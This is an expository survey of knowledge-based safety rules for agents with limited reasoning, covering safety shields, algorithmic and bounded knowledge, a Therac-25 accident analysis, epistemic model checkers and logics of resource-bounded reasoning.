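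A fallback can also be the rest of an earlier plan. The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) tries sequences of commands and keeps one that brings the robot safely to a stop. If the filter finds no new sequence at the next step, the robot can finish the old one and then stay stopped, so the filter needs to search only some of the possible sequences.

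Using a fallback reduces performance. A shield that intervenes only at the last moment can also make a system oscillate at the edge of the safe region, according to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

### When no fallback exists

Some systems can reach a state where every available action breaks a safety rule. Suppose a delivery robot must never stop on a railway crossing and must never move while its camera is blocked. If the camera fails while the robot is on a crossing, the robot must break one of these rules. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that most shields have states like this. They recommend checking before deployment that at least one action is permitted for every possible observation and every state of the shield. If the check fails, engineers have to change the system,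 for instance by keeping the robot away from crossings.

Even a system that passes can end up outside its model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that a safety filter's calculations may have no solution near the limits of what is allowed, so the filter needs a plan for that case. Zhang, Singh and colleagues propose one in *FAITH* (2026). As long as their filter can find an action that it predicts to be safe, it changes the robot's intended action as little as possible. Otherwise, it chooses an action close to the one with the lowest predicted peak harm. After a light push, their humanoid robot keeps its balance and stays clear of a person nearby. After a strong push, it gives up its balance and falls away from the person. The predictions come from a trained neural network, and Zhang and colleagues do not regard them as a formal certificate.

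A rule for such a robot needs a separate, carefully worded clause for emergencies. If the clause is "If no action is safe, do the least harm", an incomplete reasoner has no way to tell when it applies. The robot can apply "If you have not derived that any action is safe, do the least harm", but this clause also takes effect when the robot has overlooked a safe action. Telling the robot to try stopping first avoids many of these cases: "If you have not derived that any other action is safe, stop. If you cannot stop safely, choose the action with the least expected harm and report that you did so." Engineers can use the reports to check whether the robot missed a safe option.

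## Testing what a reasoning procedure can establish, with the Therac-25 as a case

If a rule lets an agent act only on what it has derived, someone has to specify how the agent derives things. *Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1994) includes this in the model. It splits an agent's local state into data, such as meter readings, and a procedure that takes the data and a statement φ and returns one of the three answers described earlier, "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of φ, written Xφ, if the procedure returns "Yes".

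### Knowledge as the output of a procedure

With X in place of K, the known-safe rule becomes

> doesᵢ(a) → Xᵢ safe(a)

A machine can follow this version directly, because it only has to run its procedure and check the output. Halpern and colleagues think that engineers often have this kind of knowledge in mind. Suppose a designer says that computer A should keep sending a message to B until it knows that B has received it. The designer usually means that A should stop when B's acknowledgement arrives, even if A could have inferred receipt earlier from a message that a third computer could only have sent after B received A's.

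A sound procedure returns "Yes" only if Kφ is true and "No" only if Kφ is false, so the rule never permits a harmful action when it uses such a procedure. This guarantee requires only the "Yes" answers to be reliable, and only for the statement safe(a).

The procedure's answers have to be reliable at every point in the system where the agent uses it, not just when it is tested. Halpern and colleagues consider two trivial procedures, one that always returns "Yes" and one that always returns "No". At any moment, one of them correctly reports whether the agent knows φ, but we wouldn't say that the agent can work this out unless it knows which one to use. Similarly, a warning lamp stuck on green is correct whenever the machine is safe, so an inspector who checks it then won't find the fault.

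Halpern and colleagues call a procedure complete if it never returns "?". A procedure that is both sound and complete returns "Yes" whenever Kφ is true. Most applications don't need full completeness, so Halpern and colleagues also define completeness for a limited list of statements and a limited set of data. If a rule about one valve contains one knowledge test, the engineer only has to show that the procedure answers that test in the situations where it comes up.

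Separating the data from the procedure also shows that an agent can improve by getting more data or a better procedure. In Halpern and colleagues' example, a naive blackjack player applies a simple method to his own cards and the exposed cards on the table. A card counter also remembers the cards from earlier rounds and has a better method for using them. The odds are against the naive player but favour a sufficiently skilled counter. A novice who wrote down every card would have the counter's data but would still lose money without the method.

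The agent's data and procedure together determine whether the procedure returns "Yes", so the agent always has the information needed to tell whether it is complying with the X version of the rule. The definition assumes that the procedure finishes within one time step of the model.

### Procedures made of fixed inference rules

Without any restrictions on the procedure, there are no general laws of algorithmic knowledge. Pucella, in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, obtains more structure by requiring the procedure to apply a fixed list of inference rules to the agent's observations. One of the examples is an eavesdropper with these rules:

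- If you have received a message, you have it.
- If you have an encrypted message and the key that unlocks it, you have its contents.
- If you have two messages joined together, you have each of them.

Suppose the eavesdropper receives a locked message, a second locked message containing the key to the first, and the key to the second. The eavesdropper unlocks the second message, takes out the key and reads the first. Without the key to the second message, the eavesdropper cannot use the rules to read the first. But Halpern and colleagues point out that the eavesdropper still knows what it says in the possible-worlds sense.

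Security requirements often combine the two kinds of knowledge. A sender may need to know (K) that an eavesdropper cannot derive (X) the secret. A plant manager might need to know that a controller will be able to derive that the pressure is too high whenever it is.

An analyst can read the properties of X directly from a fixed list of rules. Pucella also examines how hard it is to decide whether a formula about what an agent knows and can derive is true in at least one model. For one agent, this problem is NP-complete, as it is for ordinary propositional logic. It remains NP-complete for a particular list of rules if deciding what those rules can derive is in NP and each state contains few observations. With several agents, the problem is PSPACE-complete. These results describe the analyst's reasoning about agents, and an agent's own rules may be much quicker to apply.

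### Four ways to model a limited reasoner

Algorithmic knowledge is one of four approaches that Halpern and Pucella compare.

| Approach | The agent knows φ if | What the modeller has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Listed sentences | φ is on a list of known statements | The list |
| Awareness | φ is true in every world the agent considers possible, and the agent is aware of φ | The statements the agent is aware of |
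| Algorithmic knowledge | The agent's procedure returns "Yes" for φ | The procedure |
| Impossible worlds | φ is true in every world the agent considers possible, including some that break the laws of logic | The impossible worlds |

In one sense, all four approaches are equally expressive. For any finite set of statements and any consistent description of the facts, each approach has a model that fits the description and in which the agent knows exactly those statements. In the first approach, we list the statements. For algorithmic knowledge, we use a procedure that returns "Yes" only for those statements. For impossible worlds, we let the agent consider a single world in which exactly those statements are true, however illogical the result. For awareness, we let the agent consider no world possible, so that every statement is trivially true in all the worlds it considers possible, and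 we put only the chosen statements on the awareness list.

The equivalence does not hold if the agent has to consider at least one world possible. A controller might record both "the pressure is low" and "the pressure is not low" as facts. A list or a procedure can represent this controller, and an impossible-worlds model can too if it allows all the worlds the controller considers to be impossible. An awareness model cannot, because no possible world makes both statements true.

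Awareness models and impossible-worlds models differ more once probability is added, because an agent must assign probability to at least one world. In an awareness model, logically equivalent statements always have the same probability, even if the agent does not know they are equivalent. In an impossible-worlds model, they can have different probabilities, and the probabilities of a statement and its negation need not add up to 1.

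Halpern and Pucella argue that even where all four approaches can represent the same agent, the choice between them should depend on why the agent fails to derive all the consequences of its beliefs. Awareness suits an agent that lacks a concept, while a procedure suits one that cannot do the computation, as long as the modeller knows which procedure the agent uses. If Alice wonders whether Eve has decrypted a message but doesn't know how Eve would do it, it is easier for Alice to consider some worlds in which Eve is aware of the contents and others in which Eve isn't.

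Impossible worlds suit an agent that has an inaccurate picture of the possibilities. For example, someone who cannot tell whether a large number is prime will consider both answers possible, although one is mathematically impossible. Halpern and Pucella also describe one rule that allows female students to play sports and another that forbids female faculty members from playing. A person who works through the combinations one by one may include a woman who is both a student and a faculty member, without noticing that the rules both permit and forbid her to play.

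A procedure is more useful than a list of known sentences for checking a safety rule, because an engineer can run the procedure on a case that nobody has considered and see whether it returns "Yes". An engineer cannot learn anything new about the agent from the list, since someone has to decide what the agent knows before writing it.

### A human operator with one round of deduction

Nobody has a written copy of the procedure that a human operator uses. Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, therefore propose a simple approximation with three steps:

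1. The operator takes in the facts on the display.
2. She draws automatic conclusions from them, such as which of two displayed numbers is larger.
3. She applies a fixed set of "if … then" deductions from her mental model, meaning what she has learned about how the system behaves.

The third step happens only once, so she cannot use its conclusions to make further deductions. Moses and Shamo justify this limit by noting that operators often have little time, and they leave longer chains of reasoning to later work. They also assume that the display is easy to read and that the operator draws her conclusions instantly.

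In one of their examples, a pilot on final approach sees that the flaps are not fully extended and the landing gear is up. She recognises automatically that the aircraft is not ready to land. Her mental model includes the rule that an aircraft on final approach must have full flaps and its landing gear down and locked, so she concludes that she must climb away and try again.

In the plant with two pumps, what the operator can conclude depends on which deductions she has learned. Suppose she sees from the shared meter that something is drawing power. If she has learned "if the meter shows power, the pressure is low", she reaches the right conclusion in one step. If she has instead learned one deduction for pump 1 and another for pump 2, she reaches no conclusion, because she can't tell from the display which pump is running. Her trainers can do the case analysis for her and teach her only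 the result.

Moses and Shamo say that an operator boundedly knows φ, written K̂φ, if the three steps lead her to φ. They then define two requirements:

- The system is **sound** if every displayed fact and automatic conclusion is true whenever the operator has it, and every deduction in her mental model holds throughout the system.
- The system is **adequate** if it is sound and, whenever its state is bad, the operator boundedly knows that it is bad. A state is bad if it violates the system's specification.

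As an example of inadequacy, they imagine an aircraft with a single indicator for "wheels up". When the indicator is off, the wheels may be locked in the landing position or still moving into it. The pilot cannot tell which, so she may land on wheels that have not locked.

In an adequate system, the operator concludes that the state is bad exactly when it is, so the display has to distinguish every bad state from every acceptable one. The known-safe rule requires less, because an operator can follow it by holding back whenever she cannot tell whether the state is bad.

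### Why a sound operator cannot outrun her information

Moses and Shamo's main theorem connects the operator's bounded knowledge with possible-worlds knowledge:

> If the system is sound, then K̂φ → Kφ.

To prove it, suppose the operator boundedly knows φ at some point. Take any other point where her local state is the same.

1. The display and her mental model are the same at both points, so the three steps lead her to φ at the second point too.
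2. If φ is a displayed fact or an automatic conclusion, it is true at the second point, because the system is sound.
3. Otherwise, she reached φ by a deduction "if p₁, …, pₖ, then φ". Each of p₁, …, pₖ is a displayed fact or an automatic conclusion, so all of them are true at the second point. The deduction holds there as well, so φ is true.

Since φ is true at every point that the operator cannot distinguish from the original one, she knows φ in the possible-worlds sense.

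The theorem is most useful in its contrapositive form. If Kφ is false, as when the information on the display leaves φ open, no operator in a sound system boundedly knows φ, however clever or well trained she is. The argument does not assume a single round of deduction, so it applies to any reasoner whose conclusions depend only on its local state and are always true, including a computer with unlimited time.

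### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine from the Canadian company AECL. It gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, according to *Medical Devices*, an appendix to Nancy Leveson's 1995 book *Safeware*.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes two that happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator was entering a prescription and typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to leave the other values unchanged. The screen showed the values as "verified" and then displayed "beam ready", so she turned on the beam. The patient should have received 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, and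 he died five months later. Three weeks after the first overdose, the same operator corrected the same mistake for another patient, who was also overdosed and died three weeks later.

The machine had not registered the operator's corrections in time. After an operator finished entering a prescription, the software took about eight seconds to set the magnets that steer the beam. It should have checked for edits throughout, but a programming error made it stop checking after the first part. If an operator changed the mode later in the eight seconds, the screen showed the new mode and another part of the program moved the equipment in front of the beam to match it. Other settings still followed the original prescription, and the software does not seem to have checked whether they matched the new mode.

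### Two runs that look the same

Moses and Shamo model the operator's local state as containing only the status of the data (not entered, entered, or entered and then modified) and the status of the machine (not ready, ready, or treating). They compare two possible runs.

| | Run r | Run r′ |
|---|---|---|
| Operator corrects the prescription | yes | yes |
| Machine processes the correction | yes | **no** |
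| Screen before treatment | modified data, ready | modified data, ready |
| Screen during treatment | modified data, treating | modified data, treating |
| Treatment follows the corrected prescription | yes | **no** |

During treatment, the state is bad in r′ and acceptable in r, but the operator's local state is the same in both. So in r′ she does not know, in the possible-worlds sense, that the state is bad. By the theorem, no sound operator could know it, and the design cannot be adequate.

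Soundness also fails, because before treatment the operator takes "ready" to mean that the machine is ready to treat according to her corrected prescription, which is true in r but false in r′. Leveson and Turner write that the software "lied" to the operators, and that nobody can make operators responsible for checking software without giving them some way to detect its errors.

An operator could catch the overdose in r′ by assuming that every treatment after an edit is bad, but she would then be wrong in r. She could also follow the known-safe rule and refuse to turn on the beam after any edit, since she cannot tell whether the machine has processed the edit. Refusing would prevent the overdose in r′ but also block the correct treatment in r.

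Adequacy alone would not have protected the patients. The state becomes bad only when treatment starts, and the dose took less than a second, so even an operator who recognised the problem immediately would have been too late. Before pressing the key, she needed to know that the machine had processed her correction.

### Was the information really missing?

The real operator had more information than the one in the model, because she could remember how she had typed. After the second accident, Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with her to reproduce the fault. Leveson and Turner recount that she and Hager found the overdose occurred when someone edited the prescription quickly, and that with practice Hager could trigger it at will.

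Suppose we add the time of each keystroke to the operator's local state, so that a run with a fast edit no longer looks like a run with a slow one. K depends on which runs the actual machine can produce, so an operator with this local state may know, in the possible-worlds sense, that the machine has missed her correction. She would still lack the deduction in her mental model, because nobody had told her that typing speed mattered.

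Whether the operator lacked information or just hadn't drawn an inference depends on what we include in her local state. Moses and Shamo's choice of local state seems right for judging the design, since a hospital shouldn't depend on staff timing their own keystrokes. But a reviewer should check what the local state includes before accepting a proof that an operator could not have known something.

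In both Tyler accidents, the machine shut down after the beam came on and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the side of the machine explained this only as a "dose input 2" error, and an AECL technician later testified that it meant a dose that was either too high or too low. In the first accident, the monitor showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 requested. The radiation had saturated the detectors that measured the dose, so they gave a low reading and the machine could not detect the overdose.

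This looked like a familiar, harmless fault to the operator. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, reports that another clinic had an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, which staff attributed to underdoses. The Tyler operator had also learned in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. In Moses and Shamo's terms, her mental model contained a false deduction. She pressed the key to continue, and the patient, who was getting up to find help, felt another shock.

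### What the new display would achieve

Moses and Shamo propose that any edit should turn the "ready" indicator red and block further action until the machine has processed the new values. The operator then sees "ready" only when the machine is ready, which removes the false information from her display. If the block works, the machine also never treats a patient while edits are unprocessed, so the model has no bad states left for her to recognise.

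The proposed red indicator protects the patient only if the operator looks at it and understands it, while the proposed block works even if she doesn't.

The proof that the new design is satisfactory covers only the runs in the model, and Moses and Shamo assume that the device otherwise works correctly. The real machine had other faults. In January 1987, regulators learned of another overdose, in Yakima, Washington, which they attributed to a different software error. A new indicator controlled by the same software could also have been wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not ensure safety, and required a hardware interlock that would stop the beam unless the turntable was in the right position. AECL also added a circuit to shut off the beam after a single pulse if it detected too much radiation.

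The related Therac-20 had the same software error, but independent protective circuits prevented the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the machine's fuses blew as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it. Frank Borger, the physicist there, eventually traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions. The circuits protected patients even though nobody knew about the error. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that where such hardware backups still exist, software often controls them, which makes them less independent.

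### Checking in two stages

The theorem suggests checking a knowledge-based safety rule in two stages. The engineer first asks whether the agent's information guarantees the condition in the rule, so that K is true. If it does, the engineer then asks whether this particular agent will reach the conclusion. The possible results are:

| Does the information guarantee safety? | Does the agent conclude that the action is safe? | Example | What to do |
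|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | A cash machine that has lost its connection refuses to pay | Supply more information if the refusals cost too much |
| no | yes | The Therac-25 operator relies on "ready" | Correct the display, and forbid the action until then |
| yes | no | The controller with two pumps cannot reason by cases | Improve the reasoning or do it in advance |
| yes | yes | The operator has learned what the shared meter implies | Allow the action |

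Doing the stages in this order makes sense because, if K is false, the hospital would waste money on better training or a faster computer. It would instead need a different display, another sensor or a requirement that its staff can meet.

For a program, the second stage means showing that the procedure returns "Yes" in every local state where it should. If there are few such states, the engineer can run the procedure on each one. For a person, the engineer can work through Moses and Shamo's three steps for each possible display, but this shows only what someone with the assumed mental model would conclude. Moses and Shamo note that mental models change with experience and can come to include false beliefs. The Tyler operator testified that she had become insensitive to malfunction messages because they were so common. A hospital would therefore have to keep observing its operators, at work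 or in simulations, instead of checking their reasoning once.

### What model checkers cover

Model checkers for knowledge can do much of the first stage automatically. Raimondi's *Using multi-agent systems to go beyond temporal patterns verification* describes one of them, MCMAS. The engineer specifies each agent's local states and actions, and how the states change. MCMAS then computes which states of the whole system can occur and what each agent knows in them. It can check a requirement such as "whenever the machine is treating a patient incorrectly, the operator knows it". If the requirement fails, MCMAS can produce a counterexample, which for the Therac-25 would be a run like r′.

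A second tool, MCK, lets the engineer choose what an agent remembers. UNSW's *Model Checking Knowledge (MCK) in Distributed and Multi-Agent Systems* page lists observational, clock and perfect-recall versions of knowledge. In the observational version, an agent's knowledge depends on what it currently observes. The clock version adds the time, and the perfect-recall version uses everything the agent has observed so far. An engineer could use these versions to find out whether a Therac-25 operator would need to remember her own edits to detect the danger. A design that passes only with perfect recall relies on an operator who never forgets anything she has observed.

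Both tools check K, so neither shows that the agent reaches the conclusion. Raimondi acknowledges that K is a very strong notion of knowledge but considers it appropriate for many applications.

In one of Raimondi's examples, a pilot lacks awareness of a stall if the aircraft is stalling but fewer than 5% of the situations he cannot distinguish from the actual one are stalls. This test is limited because it counts situations without modeling any reasoning. It would probably classify the Air France 447 pilots as aware of the stall if we included the stall warning in their local state, although they never diagnosed the stall.

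An extension called MCMAS-X goes part of the way to the second stage. Lomuscio, Raimondi and Wózna (2007), in *Verification of the TESLA protocol in MCMAS-X*, developed it because existing model checkers covered only implicit knowledge. For each local state, the engineer lists the statements the agent is aware of. The agent explicitly knows a statement if it is on this list and K holds for it. MCMAS-X can check what follows from the lists, but not whether they are consistent or describe the agent accurately.

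MCMAS-X can also check whether an agent "may deduce" a statement, meaning that the agent's implicit knowledge of it eventually becomes explicit in at least one possible future. Lomuscio and colleagues used the tool to verify TESLA, a protocol for authenticating broadcast data. "May deduce" is too weak for a safety rule, because the operator has to deduce the danger in every future where it arises, and before she acts.

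A rule for operators should refer to something on the display that differs between the safe and unsafe cases. "Turn on the beam only if the screen shows 'ready'" fails this test on the Therac-25 because the screen shows "ready" in both runs. "Turn on the beam only if the screen shows that the machine has processed your last edit" is better, provided that engineers can show that this confirmation never appears too early, and that operators in realistic trials wait for it.

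## Reasoners limited by steps, depth or time

An operator has to deduce a danger before she can act on it, so several logics replace "the agent knows φ" with "the agent can derive φ within a given limit". The limit may apply to the number of inferences, the nesting of suppositions, the layers of "I know that you know", or the resources used on evidence.

### Counting inferences

In the step logic that Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis introduced around 1990, an agent believes at step t + 1 whatever follows from its beliefs at step t by one application of an inference rule. Suppose a controller believes at step 0 that pump 1 is running, that the pressure is low if pump 1 is running, and that opening the valve is safe if the pressure is low. At step 1 it also believes that the pressure is low, and at step 2 that opening the valve is safe. This conclusion already followed from its beliefs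 at step 0, but if the safety rule requires explicit knowledge, the controller has to wait until step 2 to open the valve.

In Ho Ngoc Duc's logic, an agent that knows φ and φ → ψ will know ψ after some reasoning, and can reach every tautology in the same way. The logic does not specify how much reasoning this takes, so it could last a second or a century. Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, therefore assigns each inference rule the time it takes. Suppose an operator needs one second to remove a double negation, two seconds for modus ponens and one second to join two statements with "and". She knows that it is not true that pump 1 is not running. She also knows that if pump 1 is running, the pressure is low.

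1. After one second, she knows that pump 1 is running.
2. After three seconds, she knows that the pressure is low.
3. After four seconds, she knows the single statement "pump 1 is running and the pressure is low".

If she has only three seconds, she can act on the second conclusion but not on the third.

Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, prove that the steps needed to reach separate premises can be added to bound the steps needed to reach a conclusion. If an agent can reach p in one step and p → q in two, it can reach q in 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps, where the last step is modus ponens. It may need fewer, because the two derivations may share steps.

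Solaki (2017), in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, objects that Rasmussen uses axioms to specify the effort reasoning takes without modelling how expending it changes what the agent knows, and develops models that show this. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents* likewise tracks which inferences are available to an agent, their order and the effort they take. Solaki also points out that people with unlimited time may still fail to reach a conclusion because they are biased or reluctant to reason. So a permission to act should depend on what the agent has derived, not on what it could derive within its resource limits.

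### Nell and Dudley

Madhura Nirkhe, Sarit Kraus and Perlis developed active logic, a successor to step logic, for agents that plan against a deadline. They developed it using a story in which a villain has tied Nell to a railway track, and Dudley has to work out a rescue plan and carry it out before the train arrives.

Suppose the train will arrive in 60 seconds and Dudley can think about one plan at a time.

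| Plan | Time to work out | Time to carry out | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the key and unlock the chain | 50 seconds | 20 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Cut through the chain | 15 seconds | 35 seconds | 50 seconds |

A planner that needed no time to think would choose the key, which takes only 20 seconds. Dudley has to cut the chain instead, and he has to choose this plan early. If he spends his first 20 seconds thinking about the key, he will finish cutting the chain after 70 seconds. Deciding which plan to think about also takes time.

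In active logic, Dudley has a belief about what time it is, and each step of reasoning updates it. He also keeps a running estimate of how long his plan will take to carry out. When the current time plus this estimate passes the deadline, he drops the plan. He doesn't need to predict how long his thinking will take, because his belief about the time updates as he thinks.

Some reasoning can still take no time in such a logic. Klassen and colleagues report Jago's criticism of the 1995 version, in which the agent believes every tautology from time 0. This happens because that version represents a belief by the set of worlds where it is true.

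### The two pumps at depth 0 and depth 1

A step count treats all inferences alike, apart from their cost. Depth-bounded Boolean logic, developed by Marcello D'Agostino, Marcelo Finger and Dov Gabbay, separates inferences that use only the agent's actual information from those that require it to suppose something. At depth 0, the agent may use rules such as these:

- From φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ.
- From ¬ψ and φ → ψ, infer ¬φ.
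- From φ ∨ ψ and ¬φ, infer ψ.

At depth 1, the agent may also suppose that some statement is true, then suppose that it is false, and keep whatever follows in both cases. At depth 2, it may make a second supposition inside the first, and so on.

The controller with two pumps knows p ∨ q (at least one pump is running), p → s and q → s (if either one is running, the pressure is low). Each rule above needs a second premise, such as p, ¬p or ¬s, and the controller has none of these. It therefore cannot derive s at depth 0, even though it now has more rules than modus ponens. At depth 1, it can split on p:

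| Supposition | Derivation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pump 1 is running | p and p → s give s | The pressure is low |
| Pump 1 is not running | ¬p and p ∨ q give q, then q and q → s give s | The pressure is low |

The choice of supposition can greatly affect how many nested suppositions a reasoner needs. Suppose the plant has ten pumps, at least one is running, and the pressure is low if any of them is. A controller that goes through the pumps one by one needs nine nested suppositions. But if it supposes that the pressure is not low, it can infer directly that each pump is not running. This contradicts the fact that at least one is running, so the controller can conclude that the pressure is low after only one split. Supposing that the action is unsafe and looking for a contradiction is often a good way to start.

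Other problems need more depth no matter what the agent supposes. For example, a manual for a plant with two switches might say that the pressure is low if both are on, if only the first is on, if only the second is on, and if neither is on. The pressure is therefore always low, but deriving this takes two nested splits. A person would probably see it immediately, so depth is an imperfect measure of how hard an inference is for people.

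### What each depth costs

With n yes-or-no facts and depth k, the agent has at most (2n)ᵏ chains of suppositions to try, because each supposition picks a fact and makes it true or false. For each chain, the agent applies the depth-0 rules until nothing new follows, which is quick.

| Facts | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | All possible worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 36 | 216 | 8 |
| 30 | 60 | 3,600 | 216,000 | about 1 billion |
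| 300 | 600 | 360,000 | 216 million | about 10⁹⁰ |

Checking all the worlds is easier than reasoning to depth 2 when there are only three facts, but with 300 facts it is infeasible, while even depth 3 remains feasible. At any fixed depth, the time grows polynomially with the number of facts, though the exponent rises with the depth.

Klassen and colleagues prove a similar result for their logic, in which k also counts nested splits. Their proof requires each piece of information to be a list of alternatives, such as "pump 1 is running, or pump 2 is running and the drain is open". Rewriting a long statement in this form can take exponential time, but they argue that an agent's information often consists of many short statements, which are easy to rewrite.

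A large enough depth reaches every consequence. In Klassen and colleagues' logic, one split for each fact that the agent has not been told directly is enough. For the two pumps, this allows three splits, though the agent needs only one. If a fixed depth worked for every problem, the full test would take only polynomial time, so no fixed depth can work for every problem unless P = NP.

### Levels of limited belief

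Levesque's 1984 logic had a single kind of explicit belief. In 2004, Yongmei Liu, Gerhard Lakemeyer and Levesque replaced it with an infinite series of belief levels. Later versions, including Klassen and colleagues', define level k as what the agent can conclude with k nested splits. The levels describe what the agent would believe with a given amount of effort, but they don't determine how much effort it should make.

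The versions differ in what the agent can believe at level 0, before it makes any effort. In a 2014 version by Lakemeyer and Levesque, an agent's information consists of clauses, which are statements that join simple facts with "or", such as "pump 1 is running or the drain is open". Klassen and colleagues show that, oddly, this agent cannot believe "either both pumps are off or both drains are open" at level 0 unless it already believes one of the two alternatives. They avoid the problem by storing partial descriptions of the world instead. In this example, one description has both pumps off and leaves the drains undecided, and the other has both drains open and leaves the pumps undecided.

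Christoph Schwering built a working reasoner based on a logic from this family and tested it on Sudoku and Minesweeper. In Minesweeper, it is easy to count the safe moves a reasoner misses at each level.

In Klassen and colleagues' logic, everything an agent believes at any level follows from its information, and raising the level never removes a belief. A controller can therefore start at level 0, act if that is enough, and raise the level only if it has time. But if its information is contradictory, raising the level can make it less safe, because it may find the contradiction and derive from it that the action is safe. Klassen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their logic.

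### Limits on "I know that you know"

People also lose track when thinking about what others know about what others know. "The pipe is empty" has no layers of knowledge, "Ann knows that the pipe is empty" has one, and "Bob knows that Ann knows that the pipe is empty" has two. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) gives each agent a limit on these layers. An agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every world compatible with the agent's information and has no more layers than the agent's limit. An agent with limit 0 can know that the pipe is empty but not that Ann knows it.

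This logic restricts nothing else. An agent with limit 0 still knows every tautology of propositional logic, and it would know immediately that the pressure is low in the plant with two pumps.

Arthaud and Rinard apply the logic to the muddy children puzzle. Suppose three children, Ann, Bob and Cat, are all muddy, and their father has said that at least one of them is. Cat says that she doesn't know whether she is muddy, and then Bob says the same. Ann can now reason as follows:

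1. Suppose I am clean.
2. Then Bob sees that I am clean. He also knows that if he were clean too, Cat would have seen two clean faces and known that she was muddy.
3. Cat did not know, so Bob would have concluded that he was muddy.
4. Bob did not know either, so I am muddy.

Ann has to think about what Bob can infer from what Cat knows, which takes two layers. In general, Arthaud and Rinard prove that if k children are muddy, a child can solve the puzzle only if her limit is at least k − 1 and she knows that it is. If she is unsure of her limit, she cannot be sure that she has taken in everything the others said. Arthaud and Rinard also prove that these conditions are sufficient if she also knows that another muddy child has a limit of at least k − 2, that this child knows of a third with at least k − 3, and so on.

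Announcements were the hardest part to model. In Arthaud and Rinard's main version, an announcement with one layer, such as "Cat does not know that she is muddy", lowers the limit of every agent who can follow it by one layer. Agents who cannot follow it are unsure whether it happened. Two simpler versions failed. In the first, an agent who hears too many announcements stops knowing anything, even tautologies. In the second, an agent who could not follow an announcement can still learn what a more capable agent learned from it.

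The limits also affect coordinated action. In the gas pipe example, worker 3 may cut only if K₃K₂K₁ψ holds, where ψ is the supervisor's order. The statement K₂K₁ψ has two layers, so if worker 3 had to know it in Arthaud and Rinard's sense, she would need a limit of at least 2. The twentieth worker in such a sequence would need 19, far more than anyone could manage. People can still carry out procedures with twenty steps because the designer has done the nested reasoning for them, and each worker only has to recognise a cue, such as a tag marking the previous step as complete.

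The muddy children could also use a cue. If they all answer the father's question at the same time, they can follow the rule "if you see m muddy children and m rounds have passed without a yes, say yes". This rule works for any number of children and contains no layers of knowledge. Cues matter even more for simultaneous action, which requires common knowledge and so more layers than any finite limit allows.

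Limiting the agents' reasoning does not make the analyst's work easier. With two or more agents, deciding whether a formula is true in some model is PSPACE-complete, as it is for agents without limits. Checking whether a formula is true in a given model takes polynomial time if there are no announcements. In the main version with announcements, this check is NP-hard, and each announcement can double the number of states.

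### Paying for evidence

The models so far take the agent's information as given and limit its reasoning. Majer and colleagues instead limit the information it can gather, not its reasoning. In their logic, Fₐφ means that evidence for φ is available on budget a. For a robot exploring a network of paths, the budget might be a distance, and Fₐφ holds if the robot can establish φ by travelling no further than a.

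Suppose it takes an inspector two minutes to read the shared meter and one minute to look up each of the two facts about the pumps and the pressure. She can gather all three pieces of information in four minutes. In this logic, she can also establish "the pressure is low" in the same four minutes, because whatever follows from evidence an agent can obtain requires no further resources. Majer and colleagues allow that obtaining evidence for a tautology may take resources, as a hard mathematical proof does. But the same principle means that an agent with enough resources to establish one tautology can establish all of them with the same resources.

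Majer and colleagues set a separate budget for finding objections, which is their most useful idea for safety. A claim is justified on budgets a and b if the agent can obtain evidence for it on budget a, and that evidence is compatible with every consistent piece of evidence obtainable on budget b. Knowledge also requires the supporting evidence to be true. If both budgets are small, a claim can be justified because nobody looked far enough to find a problem, which they compare to the spread of unsubstantiated claims on social networks. An inspector who spends an hour looking for signs that a valve is safe but only a minute looking for signs that it isn't has the same problem. A rule that relies on inspections should therefore require a minimum effort to find contrary evidence.

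The following table lists what each kind of budget leaves free.

| What the budget limits | Model | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of inference rules | Rasmussen | Gathering evidence |
| Nested suppositions | Klassen and colleagues | Gathering evidence, and simple inferences without suppositions |
| Layers of knowledge | Arthaud and Rinard | Gathering evidence, and all propositional reasoning |
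| Evidence | Majer and colleagues | All reasoning from the evidence |

A safety argument that uses one of these models needs a separate reason to think the agent can manage what the last column lists.

### When to stop thinking

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass study games in which computation reduces a player's payoff. In one example, a player must say whether a large number is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and the player can decline and take $1. The player should always work out the answer if computation is free, but if it costs money, the player should decline when the number is so large that the computation would cost more than the extra dollar it could earn.

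Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian apply a similar idea to the design of agents. An ideal agent would always choose the best action, but no real machine can do this if the calculation takes too long. They call a program bounded optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment, taking thinking time into account. Because finding such a program can be very hard, they also define a weaker standard. For large enough problems, the program must do at least as well as any program on the original machine, but it may run on a machine that is faster by a fixed factor.

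Both approaches maximise expected benefit, so the best program may stop reasoning and take a risk. Under the known-safe rule, however, stopping early reduces the performance of a sound reasoner with a fallback but not its safety. Engineers can therefore use almost any method to decide when the reasoner should stop, even a learned one that nobody can verify, as long as a separate timer enforces the deadline for the fallback.

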